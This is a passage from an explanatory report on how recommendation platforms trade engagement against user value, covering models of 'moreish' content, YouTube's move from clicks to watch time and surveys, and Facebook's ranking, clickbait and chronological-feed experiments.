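A company can also learn from how many people use the service. Suppose two viewers have outside options worth 1 and 1.5, with v = 2 and q = 0.9 for both. At a moreishness of about 0.77, both use the service and watch 13.3 items each, or 26.7 in total. At 10/11, the viewer with the better outside option leaves and the other watches 20, so the average session grows by half while total viewing falls by a quarter. A company that counted total viewing would stop at 0.77, which is better for the viewers than 10/11 but still far above their optimum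 of zero. Companies can also judge content by whether people return, which the section on Netflix, Spotify and Pinterest covers.

Interface changes can both test whether content is moreish and help users who watch more than they want. The paper treats a suggested break as an item with low value and low moreishness that leaves the viewer's appetite intact. If breaks replace a random tenth of a feed with p = 0.9, and each break takes as long as a video but has no value or moreishness, the feed's averages become p = 0.81, q = 0.91 and v = 1.8. Sessions shorten from 19 items to about 15, and utility rises from 1 to 4.6. In a feed with no moreishness, the same breaks lower utility from 10 to 8.9 because they only interrupt. If many people leave at a break, the company learns that its content is moreish.

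Autoplay works the other way, making the reflective self less likely to regain control. If a company turns on autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

The paper extends the model to pages that show several thumbnails, from which the viewer picks one. More thumbnails give the reflective self better options, but they also make it likelier that at least one tempts the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, a set of five has a 67 per cent chance. A company that chooses the number of thumbnails to maximize engagement will therefore usually show too many. The paper also gives a counterexample in which showing more thumbnails is better for the viewer but leads her to watch less, because she fears getting drawn in and becomes choosier about staying.

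### Where the assumptions are weakest

The model draws every item independently from one unchanging pool, whereas real feeds put the most promising items first and adjust to what the viewer has just watched. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that a session uses up only a small fraction of a platform's stock, so the pool hardly changes while someone watches. This addresses depletion of the stock, but not adaptation to the viewer. If a feed adapted within ten minutes to show more of what the viewer can't resist, p would rise as the session went on.

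The model also assumes that the viewer's interest switches off all at once. Results are similar in the paper's alternative version, where items lose value gradually over a session. As moreishness rises, sessions lengthen, shorten whenever the viewer decides to leave one item earlier, and then lengthen again.

The most important assumption is that the viewer forecasts correctly. She can do this without knowing p or q if she knows how her visits tend to turn out, which a regular user could learn from experience. But the phone experiment in the previous section suggested that people only partly recognise their self-control problems. Suppose a viewer believes moreishness is 0.9 when it is 0.95. She expects a utility of 1, so she opens the app, watches 29 items and ends up 9 worse off than if she had stayed away. The company sees its longest sessions yet, without the sudden departure that might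 have warned it.

Kleinberg and colleagues also leave habit for later work. In their model, yesterday's session has no effect on how hard it is to stop watching today.

### Misreading or profit

Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately set profit aside, and many critics would object that profit explains the whole problem. A service that sells advertisements earns more the longer people stay, so it may have little incentive to learn which minutes they wanted. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (2026) measures a platform's welfare by the number of posts people view, and notes that this gives the platform an incentive to push them past the point at which they would rationally stop. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user with two selves and a platform that gains from longer sessions, for instance through advertising. In one example, the user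 of a music service with autoplay wants calm music while she works but listens for longer when it plays something else. If she uses the service whatever it plays, the service has no reason to switch to calm music, so her reflective self has to use it less to steer it.

Seeking profit can lower quality even when no one misunderstands anyone else. In the model of *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), when a platform's advertising revenue rises, it shows an item to more people and invests less in the item's quality. Competition adds to the pressure. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers what Instagram might do if a competitor switched to addictive content that lengthened sessions but made people less likely to return. The competitor would become worse at attracting users, but Instagram might still cut its advertisements to compete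 for engagement, and could end up with more usage and less profit. Video makers also respond to what a platform rewards. In the model of *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), they can raise engagement with gimmicks as well as with better work.

Viewing data can't settle the dispute, because in the example with q = 0.9, a kind company that mistakes long sessions for happy ones and a greedy company that earns money on every item both choose a moreishness of 10/11. They would act differently only after a good survey, when the kind company would cut moreishness to zero and accept sessions half as long, while the greedy one would change nothing. The best evidence is therefore what companies do once they learn that a change has made sessions longer and users less satisfied. The histories of YouTube and Facebook in the next two sections include such decisions.

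It is hard to believe that large platforms are simply ignorant of what users value, since they run surveys. But the predictions they build from the answers are weak, so they could still be making honest mistakes. Lerman calls the mismatch between what algorithms optimise and what people value "functional, not intended", which fits the misreading view, but an unintended mismatch can persist because it is profitable. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that their model is useful even if profit causes much of the problem, because a regulator who wants to restrict harmful practices has to know which ones exploit users' psychology. This seems right, and it makes the two explanations less opposed than they first appear.

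### Popular items and niche items

Engagement can mislead even when viewers have perfect self-control. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who always pick what they value most, whether that is one of two recommended items or an option elsewhere. In the model, popular items are fairly good for everybody, while niche items are worth a lot to a few people and slightly less than nothing to the rest. For example, if one person in 100 values a niche item at 99 and the others value it at −1, its average value is zero.

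Engagement in this model counts whether a user picks a recommended item, however much she enjoys it. When fans of the niche are rare enough, a company gets the most engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never finds out who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues propose showing one popular and one niche item at first, then dropping the niche items for users whose choices suggest they aren't fans. For a company that gives each round 99 per cent of the weight of the one before, this lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises utility by 53.4 per cent. If the company cares only about the present round, engagement falls by 10.6 per cent and utility rises by 29.3 per cent.

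The large gain in utility comes from an extreme assumption. The calculation applies as fans become vanishingly rare, and in the model each fan's enjoyment grows as their number shrinks. Nearly the whole gain therefore goes to a tiny group of fans with extremely high enjoyment. In simulations with less extreme tastes, the same pattern appeared for only some distributions of taste.

Demanding content may suffer in this way. Only a few people enjoy a lecture series on medieval law, and most find it a chore, so a ranking by average engagement would place it very low even if nobody was weak-willed. An easy video about model trains could rank low for the same reason.

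### Recommending what people will actually choose

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) also models a conflict between two selves, but it models which item a person picks instead of how long she stays. Each item has an enrichment, its value to her, and a temptation, its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest weighted sum of the two, and her options include whatever she could do off the platform.

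A recommender that offers only the most enriching items may not be the best one, because users may put off watching them. One of the researchers chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, as a first DVD rental and returned it unwatched after four months. The researcher finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

The table uses activities from the paper with invented numbers. Enrichment has a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75.

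| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Cat video | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Gambling, off the platform | 0 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Exam revision, off the platform | 12 | 0 | 3 |

If the user's alternative is gambling and the service offers only the lecture, she gambles and gets no enrichment. If it offers only the science show, she watches it and gets 6. If it offers all three videos, she picks the cat and gets 1, so she is worse off than with the science show alone. A student whose alternative is exam revision watches the science show if it is offered and gets 6, but if the service offers only the lecture, she goes back to her books and gets 12. The best recommendation for her is therefore one she will turn down, which conflicts with the interests of a company that depends on viewing time.

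Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users, and it beat rankings by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the videos were more enriching than the alternatives, even ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment, because it kept people away from those worse alternatives. A further test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks. The results show that the method works on people who behave as the model assumes. The researchers also say it suits YouTube or Netflix better than X or Instagram, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same.

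### Which self should count

Both models of temptation judge a person's welfare by the preferences of the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat these as the person's "actual" preferences, and their numbers depend on this choice. In the session of 19 items with a utility of 1, the nine unwanted items have no value and affect utility only through the time they take. If each of them gave the viewer pleasure worth 1, her utility would be 10, the same as with no moreishness. Anyone who thinks that silly videos after a hard day have some value will want to give these items a value above zero.

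Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by arguing that every recommender has to serve either the user's impulsive self or their reflective self, and that a feed built on clicks serves the impulsive one. They add that users who could choose a system at the start would always choose the one that serves their long-term goals. But the reflective self makes that initial choice, so it leaves out the impulsive self's preferences. The choice may also be wishful, as when people fill a rental queue with documentaries they don't end up watching.

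Anwar and colleagues assume that temptation affects the ratings people give afterwards, though less than it affects their choices. Ratings are therefore also an imperfect measure of what people want on reflection.

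## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to viewer surveys

YouTube first ranked its recommendations by clicks, then added viewing time, and later viewers' ratings. Most public information about these changes comes from Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who joined in 2011 and took charge of search and recommendations. He is describing his own decisions, and YouTube has published little of the data behind them.

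### What clicks selected

In 2008 YouTube showed everyone the same list of popular videos. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post on YouTube's blog that few people watched them and that most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. Engineers later used machine learning to recommend whatever would get the most clicks. Business Insider reports that views rose sharply, but that people often switched from one video to the next instead of finishing long ones.

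Goodrow's example is a viewer looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a promising thumbnail and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking, and so on until she reaches the footage. If that takes her five clicks, a system that counts clicks records five successes, whereas a good first recommendation would have produced only one. A 2012 YouTube post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, mentioned thumbnails that showed cleavage as a cruder way of attracting clicks.

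Misleading thumbnails make a video tempting to start without making it easy to follow. For example, the fan's monologue may take more concentration to follow than the tennis.

### "Watch time, and only watch time"

Goodrow used this phrase as the subject line of an email to YouTube's leaders in September 2011. He and Susan Wojcicki, who later became YouTube's chief executive, recall the argument that followed in *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters* (Wojcicki and Goodrow, 2017). Goodrow asked colleagues to imagine two videos on tying a bow tie. One teaches the knot in a minute. The other is ten minutes long and full of jokes, but may leave viewers unable to tie the knot. Colleagues from Google Search wanted to rank the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one. He held that viewers were "by definition" happier watching even two minutes of the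 long video than all of the short one.

This takes revealed preference to an extreme by defining happiness as time spent. The definition can fail, as it did with the padded course in the previous section, where the learner stayed twice as long and got half the benefit.

YouTube switched to ranking suggested videos by watch time in March 2012 and later extended the change to search. It favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, so a short clip that led to an hour of further viewing could do well.

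Goodrow's post says that views fell by 20 per cent at once, while the 2012 announcement says that total viewing time rose immediately. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Goodrow's post, also report a long-term increase in retention, but the post gives no retention figure. Wojcicki and Goodrow say that daily views soared over the next four years, but the whole service was growing fast then, so the rise is weak evidence of what the ranking change did.

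The switch also cost money at first, because YouTube showed advertisements only before videos began and people were starting fewer videos. But Goodrow also expected longer viewing to bring in more advertising, which would attract more video makers and then more viewers, so a company that cared only about long-run revenue could have made the same choice.

In November 2012 YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. Goodrow says that from then on it measured how every change affected watch time. Engineers looked for improvements as small as 0.2 per cent and found about 150 of them in 2016. If each had added exactly 0.2 per cent, the compounded gains would have raised viewing by about 35 per cent. The engineers could not tell from watch time alone which of these changes helped people find better videos and which made it harder to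 stop. YouTube reached its goal in autumn 2016.

### Why minutes favour long videos

Ranking by minutes watched favors long videos, because a one-minute video can add at most one minute per viewing. An excellent short lesson can therefore rank behind a mediocre long video that most people abandon. Ranking by the percentage watched favors short videos instead, since they reach high percentages more easily, as YouTube told Social Media Today. YouTube says on a help page that it uses both absolute and relative watch time.

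Another way to correct for length is to divide a video's average viewing time by the typical viewing time for videos of the same length. The figures here are invented.

| Video | Length | Average time watched | Percentage watched | Typical time for this length | Average ÷ typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow-tie lesson | 1 min | 0.9 min | 90% | 0.6 min | 1.5 |
| Comic bow-tie video | 10 min | 3 min | 30% | 4 min | 0.75 |
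| Lecture on knots | 40 min | 12 min | 30% | 8 min | 1.5 |

The lecture ranks first by a wide margin in minutes watched, and the lesson ranks last. The lesson ranks first in percentage watched, while the lecture ties with the comic video. The lesson and the lecture tie in the last column because viewers watch each of them 50% longer than they watch competing videos of the same length.

This correction has problems too. If video makers pad most ten-minute videos, padding becomes typical for that length and the ratio no longer penalises it. Someone who learns the knot in 20 seconds and leaves will look like a dissatisfied viewer. The ratio also treats 0.9 minutes and 12 minutes as equal successes, although people who stay for 12 minutes have given up much more of their time. How much that extra time should count is a judgement, as with the weights in a value function.

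In its 2012 post, YouTube said that some video makers had shortened their videos to raise the percentage watched, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. It advised against both, since a longer video can also lose viewers.

The length bias doesn't by itself favour low-effort content. Raw minutes favour a long lecture as much as a long chat show if people watch both for the same amount of time. The chat show may still have an advantage because a tired viewer will find it easier to keep watching. Correcting for length won't remove that advantage, because it depends on the viewer's effort.

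### Fewer trashy videos, less viewing, then more

During the push for a billion hours, YouTube stopped recommending what Goodrow calls "trashy, tabloid-style" videos. His example is "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down by half a per cent after three weeks, but it had more than recovered after three months. Goodrow attributes this to people looking for more satisfying videos once the gruesome ones were harder to find.

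The book gives no figure for the later gain. Goodrow wrote in a 2021 post that demoting such videos raised watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. Cunningham and colleagues, citing the book, say the comparison was with a holdout group. A holdout group matters because YouTube was growing quickly, so watch time would probably have risen over three months whatever it did to tabloid videos. All these accounts rely on Goodrow, and the data are not public, so outsiders can't check the margin of error or how YouTube decided which videos were trashy.

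YouTube was looking for gains of 0.2 per cent, so a loss of half a per cent mattered. If it had judged the change on watch time alone, in a launch test of a week or two, it would probably have rejected it. Goodrow says YouTube kept the change because it was better for viewers and reduced clickbait, which is some evidence against the view that the company cared only about watch time. The evidence would be stronger if the loss had lasted, because YouTube would then have had to choose between watch time and what it thought was good for people. Facebook saw a similar reversal in a test involving clickbait, which the next section covers.

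The test supports only the conclusion that a few weeks of watch time can be a poor guide to watch time in the following months. It measured only watch time, so it can't show whether people liked the change. The demotion also targeted shocking thumbnails, which attract attention through alarm, rather than videos that are easy to watch. A quiet film of a train journey takes less effort to watch and would not have been demoted.

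### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

In his 2021 post, Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. Those hours would count as a success if measured by watch time. From 2015, YouTube also used viewer surveys. It asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, then asks why they gave it a high or low rating. Only time spent on videos rated four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime".

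Few viewings come with a survey rating, so YouTube trains a model on the ratings it has to predict the rest from what it knows about viewers and videos. It tests the predictions against real answers left out of the training. A 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, describes how YouTube makes these predictions with a deep neural network and uses them in ranking.

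These predictions may be weak. At the workshop, an unnamed platform, which may not have been YouTube, reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers. At that level, predictions account for 4 per cent of the variation in real answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, then of two videos, the one with the higher prediction gets the better answer about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

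Such a weak signal can still be useful for ranking because there are many candidates to choose from. Under the same assumption, picking the video with the highest prediction out of 100 raises the expected answer by about half a standard deviation. Perfect predictions would raise it by about 2.5 standard deviations.

Survey results would still be biased by who chooses to reply, even if YouTube collected more answers. Suppose 1,000 people watch a clip, 100 love it and 900 regret watching. If 20 per cent of those who loved it answer the survey but only 2 per cent of those who regretted it do, YouTube receives 20 good ratings and 18 bad ones. The clip appears to please 53 per cent of its viewers when it pleases 10 per cent. Testing the model on answers kept out of training will not expose the error, because those answers come from the same kinds of people.

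A company can correct for this by reweighting the answers, but only if it can observe something that separates the groups. If all the fans subscribe to the channel and nobody else does, YouTube can see that subscribers reply ten times as often and count each non-subscriber's answer ten times. The 18 bad ratings then count as 180, which gives the true figure of 10 per cent. Meta makes this kind of correction in surveys about Reels, its short videos, according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Outlines How It’s Improved Its Reels Recommendations*. By Meta's own figures, its recommendations now match users' true interests more than 70 per cent of the time, up from 48.3 per cent.

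Survey wording also affects the answers. People tend to choose the top of a five-point scale, so one YouTube survey offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which makes it easier to distinguish good videos from excellent ones.

Valued watch time also keeps much of the bias toward longer videos. A one-minute lesson rated five stars adds one minute to the total, while a padded ten-minute video rated four stars adds ten. A rating given soon after viewing can't measure whether the viewer remembers the lesson a month later. Goodrow notes that some people are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore uses separate models, trained on human evaluators' judgements, to demote some videos regardless of their ratings.

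### What YouTube says it optimises now

When Fortune (2019) reported on YouTube's new internal metrics, the company declined to discuss them and did not say whether it had abandoned watch time. In February 2026 Goodrow told a Los Angeles jury that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" and aims to give people value, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). The opposing lawyer questioned him about the billion-hour goal. Neither his denial nor the old goal establishes how the present system works, because a company can drop such a goal and still give watch time a large weight in its ranking.

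A current YouTube help page lists two goals for the recommendation system: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. YouTube groups its signals into appeal (whether people choose a video), engagement (whether they stay) and satisfaction (whether they enjoyed it). In early 2025 Todd Beaupré, YouTube's director of growth and discovery, gave much the same account to his colleague Rene Ritchie, the company's liaison to video makers. Search Engine Journal reported from their conversation that YouTube uses surveys in addition to clicks and watch time.

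Beaupré went further in an interview on a YouTube-run channel in September 2026, which PPC Land summarised. He said YouTube aims for long-term value, which it judges by whether people return and feel the service delivered value. He said not all viewing time is valuable, giving the example of someone who waits through a video for a payoff that never comes. He also said no signal has a fixed weight. Time may matter more on a television, and a like may matter more on a phone, where it is easier to give. Ritchie was again the interviewer, and PPC Land notes that Beaupré offered no data.

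The stated goal also covers Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief vertical videos, though the signals vary by format. A Short starts playing without a click, so the viewer first decides whether to swipe it away. An older account in Search Engine Journal describes a Shorts view as a sign that someone had decided to watch. Since August 2026, YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, so its public totals no longer show how many people made that decision, although it still pays video makers on a stricter count. In June 2026, it replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, which removed one easy way to show dissatisfaction.

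Beaupré attributes the success of short videos partly to decision fatigue, and says a swipeable feed "eases the burden of decisionmaking". By YouTube's own account, then, Shorts appeal to viewers partly because they take less effort to start. He says the company is following demand. But PPC Land had reported in December 2025 that YouTube gave Shorts space on its home page at the expense of longer videos, so outsiders can't separate the effect of demand from that of the layout.

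YouTube has since said it will stop recommending unoriginal Shorts (Romero, 2026, *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*). This rule concerns how people make videos, not how easy the videos are to watch. The same is true of the question of AI-generated Shorts, which a later section discusses.

Independent evidence on these claims is thin. PPC Land reported that seven large Shorts channels lost much of their audience from 7 September 2025, which one observer took as a sign that YouTube had changed its formula. Losses at seven channels can't show what any new formula rewards, or whether viewers were happier with it. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested the buttons for rejecting recommendations and found that they had little effect on the suggestions shown while a video plays. In its survey of 300 American adults who used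 YouTube, 44 per cent did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Those who knew of it rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5.

That study predates the recent statements and concerns the buttons rather than overall satisfaction. YouTube could run a direct test by randomly assigning viewers to feeds with or without the survey predictions, then comparing how many in each group returned months later and what they thought of the time they had spent. It already has the surveys and says it has hundreds of experiments running at any time.

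## Facebook: comments, clickbait and feeds in date order

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told product teams to shift their focus from relevant content to helping users have "more meaningful social interactions", as Fortune (2018) reported. He said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall, whereas YouTube had for years treated longer viewing as a success.

### Thirty points for a comment

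Zuckerberg's stated reason was research suggesting that passive viewing, notably of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. The company also had a less public reason, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook's teams never established the cause of these declines, but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of the problem.

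Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher up. The Deccan Herald gave the example of a long comment on a relative's photo, which might lift the photo above a video with fewer comments. Internally, Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system.

| Action | Points |
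|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Without those multipliers, a hypothetical video with 1,000 likes and 10 long comments earns 1,300 points. A family photo with 40 likes and 50 long comments earns 1,540, more than the video, even though far fewer people responded to it. A post that starts a quarrel and gets the same number of likes and long comments as the photo also earns 1,540.

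In tests in August 2018, users spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day. One internal memo also reported that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

### Anger also produces comments

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If the ranking treated every comment as significant, the comments alone counted as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble spreading. Peretti had a stake in the ranking,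 because BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped 13 per cent in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo and shared his concern.

Political parties told Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own nastiness, so these accounts are weaker evidence than an experiment. Facebook's researchers nevertheless concluded that the heavy weight on reshares had amplified angry voices.

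Commenting takes more effort than liking, and Facebook's rise in daily users is consistent with the workshop participants' view that effortful actions matter more for retention. But people also comment when they are angry, even on a post as easy to read as BuzzFeed's list. Facebook had moved its feed away from passive video, which takes little effort to watch, but the new points gave no particular advantage to content that takes more effort to consume.

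Evidence on how users felt about the change is mixed. In Facebook's repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many people said their feeds had got worse. Yet in a holdout experiment that year, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 per cent, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Both results could be right. If publishers wrote angrier posts to suit the new ranking, the holdout group saw those posts too, so comparing the groups would not show the damage. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the same problem about later experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which could not measure changes in what people post.

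Facebook's next decisions help show whether it misread its users or put its own interests first. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting health and civic posts based on the comments and shares it predicted they would get further down a chain of reshares. Staff proposed extending this to other subjects. Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a memo by the manager who briefed him, would not launch the change if it materially reduced the interactions metric. The company already knew about the side effects by then, so an honest misreading doesn't explain his position well. In 2021, after criticism of Facebook's role in the attack on the US Capitol, the company went further for political posts and stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares.

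### The delayed cost of clickbait

Facebook's ranking also contained quality terms. Some targeted clickbait, which promises more than it delivers, and others targeted advertising farms, which are websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. To test their effect, Facebook removed some of the terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the terms against clickbait and advertising farms made the most difference.

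After one month, people in this group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a leaked document and the second from a 2023 book by Horwitz, and they give no figure for the second. People probably clicked on misleading headlines at first, then found the feed disappointing and visited less, but the experiment did not test this directly.

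A two-week launch test would have favoured removing the terms. YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos showed a similar reversal within three months. The reversal at Facebook may have taken much longer, but the reported figures don't show when it happened. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) recommends that platforms run holdout experiments for at least 12 months, publish the results and let independent auditors check them, though even a year might have been too short to detect this loss.

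The experiment probably also understated the harm of clickbait. Only a small group lost the protection, so publishers had little reason to produce more clickbait. If Facebook had removed the terms for everyone, clickbait would have earned publishers more, and they would probably have produced more of it. The result still concerns misleading content rather than easy content, since an honest video of a puppy is easy to watch but would not have triggered either term.

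### Fewer notifications, sent to different people

Notifications raise the same conflict between short-term gains and long-term losses. A notification that gets a click looks like a success, but too many may lead people to turn notifications off. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the chance that a user will turn off push notifications among the things Facebook predicts.

Meta (2022) described an experiment with Instagram's daily digest, a notification that lists friends' new stories. Instagram had been sending the digest to people who were likely to click on it. Many of them were heavy users who would have seen the stories anyway. Engineers therefore ran an experiment in which each digest due to go out had a 50 per cent chance of being dropped. They used the results to train a model that estimates a digest's incremental value:

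incremental value = probability of being active if Instagram sends it − probability of being active if it doesn't

In an invented example, Ann has a 60 per cent chance of clicking on the digest, but it raises her chance of using Instagram that day only from 95 to 96 per cent. Ben has a 20 per cent chance of clicking, but the digest raises his chance of using the app from 20 to 30 per cent. The new model ranks Ben above Ann, unlike a model that predicts clicks, because the digest raises his chance of using the app by ten times as much as hers.

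Meta says the new model let it send substantially fewer digests with no decline in engagement, but it doesn't say how many fewer or how long it tracked users afterwards. The method corrects only one fault of clicks as a measure. It distinguishes visits that a notification caused from visits that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't show whether people were glad of the extra visits. Ben may have been using Instagram less on purpose, in which case the new model selects him for a reminder he doesn't want.

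Three years later, Meta was still training notification models on clicks and time spent. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) warns that such models can keep promoting the same creators and types of product until notifications "feel spammy" and people disable them.

### Putting posts in date order

If ranking by engagement causes these problems, the simplest remedy is to show the newest posts first. Platforms have tested this several times. In 2018 Facebook gave some users a feed mostly in date order, and after ten days the time they spent on it had fallen by 3 per cent and was still falling. In a larger experiment around the 2020 US election, date-ordered feeds reduced time spent by an average of about 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. In Twitter's long-running comparison group, users with a date-ordered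 feed saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

In the 2020 experiment, the date-ordered feed also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. If the number of posts people saw on Facebook fell by a fifth, as the time they spent there did, they still saw about 36 per cent more untrustworthy posts than before. Political content increased on both services, while uncivil content decreased on Facebook, according to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). On Twitter, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8 per cent higher for users with the date-ordered feed.

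Part of the reason is that date order favors accounts that post most often. An account that posts every twenty minutes is always near the top, so it's easy to miss a friend who posts once a month.

The quality terms in the normal feed, rather than engagement ranking, may explain the apparent protection from bad content in these results. In a hypothetical example, untrustworthy sources supply 4 per cent of posts in a date-ordered feed. Ranking by engagement alone raises this to 6 per cent, and adding quality terms cuts it to 3. An experiment that compared only the date-ordered feed with the one using both engagement and quality terms would find that ranking reduces untrustworthy posts, even though its engagement part increases them. The clickbait experiment shows why it matters to separate these effects. A better test would also include a feed with engagement ranking but no quality terms,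 and a date-ordered feed with all the quality terms.

The fall in time spent is just as hard to interpret. Ranking saves people from scrolling past posts that don't interest them, and a user who gives up on a date-ordered feed may have missed her sister's news. Or she may have stopped when she reached posts she had already seen, and gone to bed earlier. Jonathan Stray, one of the workshop's organisers, argues in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press) that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is a fair presumption, but the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok also kept using it.

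Switching ranking off may not undo its effects. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users of X, published in *Nature* in 2026, turning on the ranked feed shifted political opinions towards conservative views, and the shift persisted after people went back to date order (Scimex, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*). The researchers suspected that first exposure to ranking permanently changes behaviour; people might, for example, keep following accounts that the ranked feed introduced (PsyPost, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). If so, the 2020 experiment's finding of no change in political attitudes doesn't show that ranking had never affected them.

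Few people choose date order for themselves. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of users opted out of the ranked feed. Moehring and colleagues argue that platforms don't have to choose between date order and today's ranking, because they can also rank posts by survey answers, by quality or by whether they appeal to opposing groups.

### Why well-being hardly moves

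Facebook said its 2018 ranking change was meant to improve well-being. To test this, it surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a group that had kept the old one for six months. It found no difference in general well-being.

This could mean that the change did nothing, or that its effect was too small to detect. Researchers express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A standard test needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.01, it needs 25 times as many, or about 157,000 in each group. If Facebook's survey had two equal groups, it would probably have detected an effect of 0.02 but would more likely than not have missed one of 0.01.

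There are good reasons to expect effects of this size. Health, money, work and family matter more to most people's happiness than a feed does, and a ranking change replaces only some of the posts in one feed. Even leaving Facebook for four weeks produced only small but significant improvements in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety in an experiment by Allcott, Eichmeyer, Gentzkow and others. Changing the order of posts should usually have a smaller effect than leaving altogether.

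Effects on specific outcomes are easier to detect than effects on broad ones. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2 per cent, while general well-being did not measurably change. It is easier still to change what people see. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment that substantially reduced the number of posts people saw from politically like-minded sources. They also saw fewer uncivil posts and fewer posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation. After a two-month experiment on Bluesky, a smaller social network with a left-leaning user base, the researcher William Brady likewise concluded that ranking shapes what people see more reliably than what they do, according to Northwestern University (2026).

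The largest independent test so far also failed to show an improvement in well-being. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X in a study of 9,386 people, some of whom kept the normal feeds for comparison. Over six months, the five alternative rankings, taken together, reduced hostility between supporters of opposing parties by 0.027 standard deviations but had no detectable effect on well-being. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds.

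One of the five rankings added articles from 95 credible news sources, until news made up as much as 15 per cent of the feed. This ranking reduced hostility but did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers don't know why the experiences were worse, but they note that bad news can upset people and that the added articles may have displaced posts users valued.

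Longer experiments don't always find an effect either. For nine years, Facebook showed no advertisements in the feeds of a random group of users. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used a sample of 53,083 people and found no significant difference between this group and other users in how much they gained from Facebook. The researchers based their measure on how much people had to be paid to deactivate Facebook. As the TikTok study showed, that kind of measure can reflect a wish to avoid being left out as well as any enjoyment.

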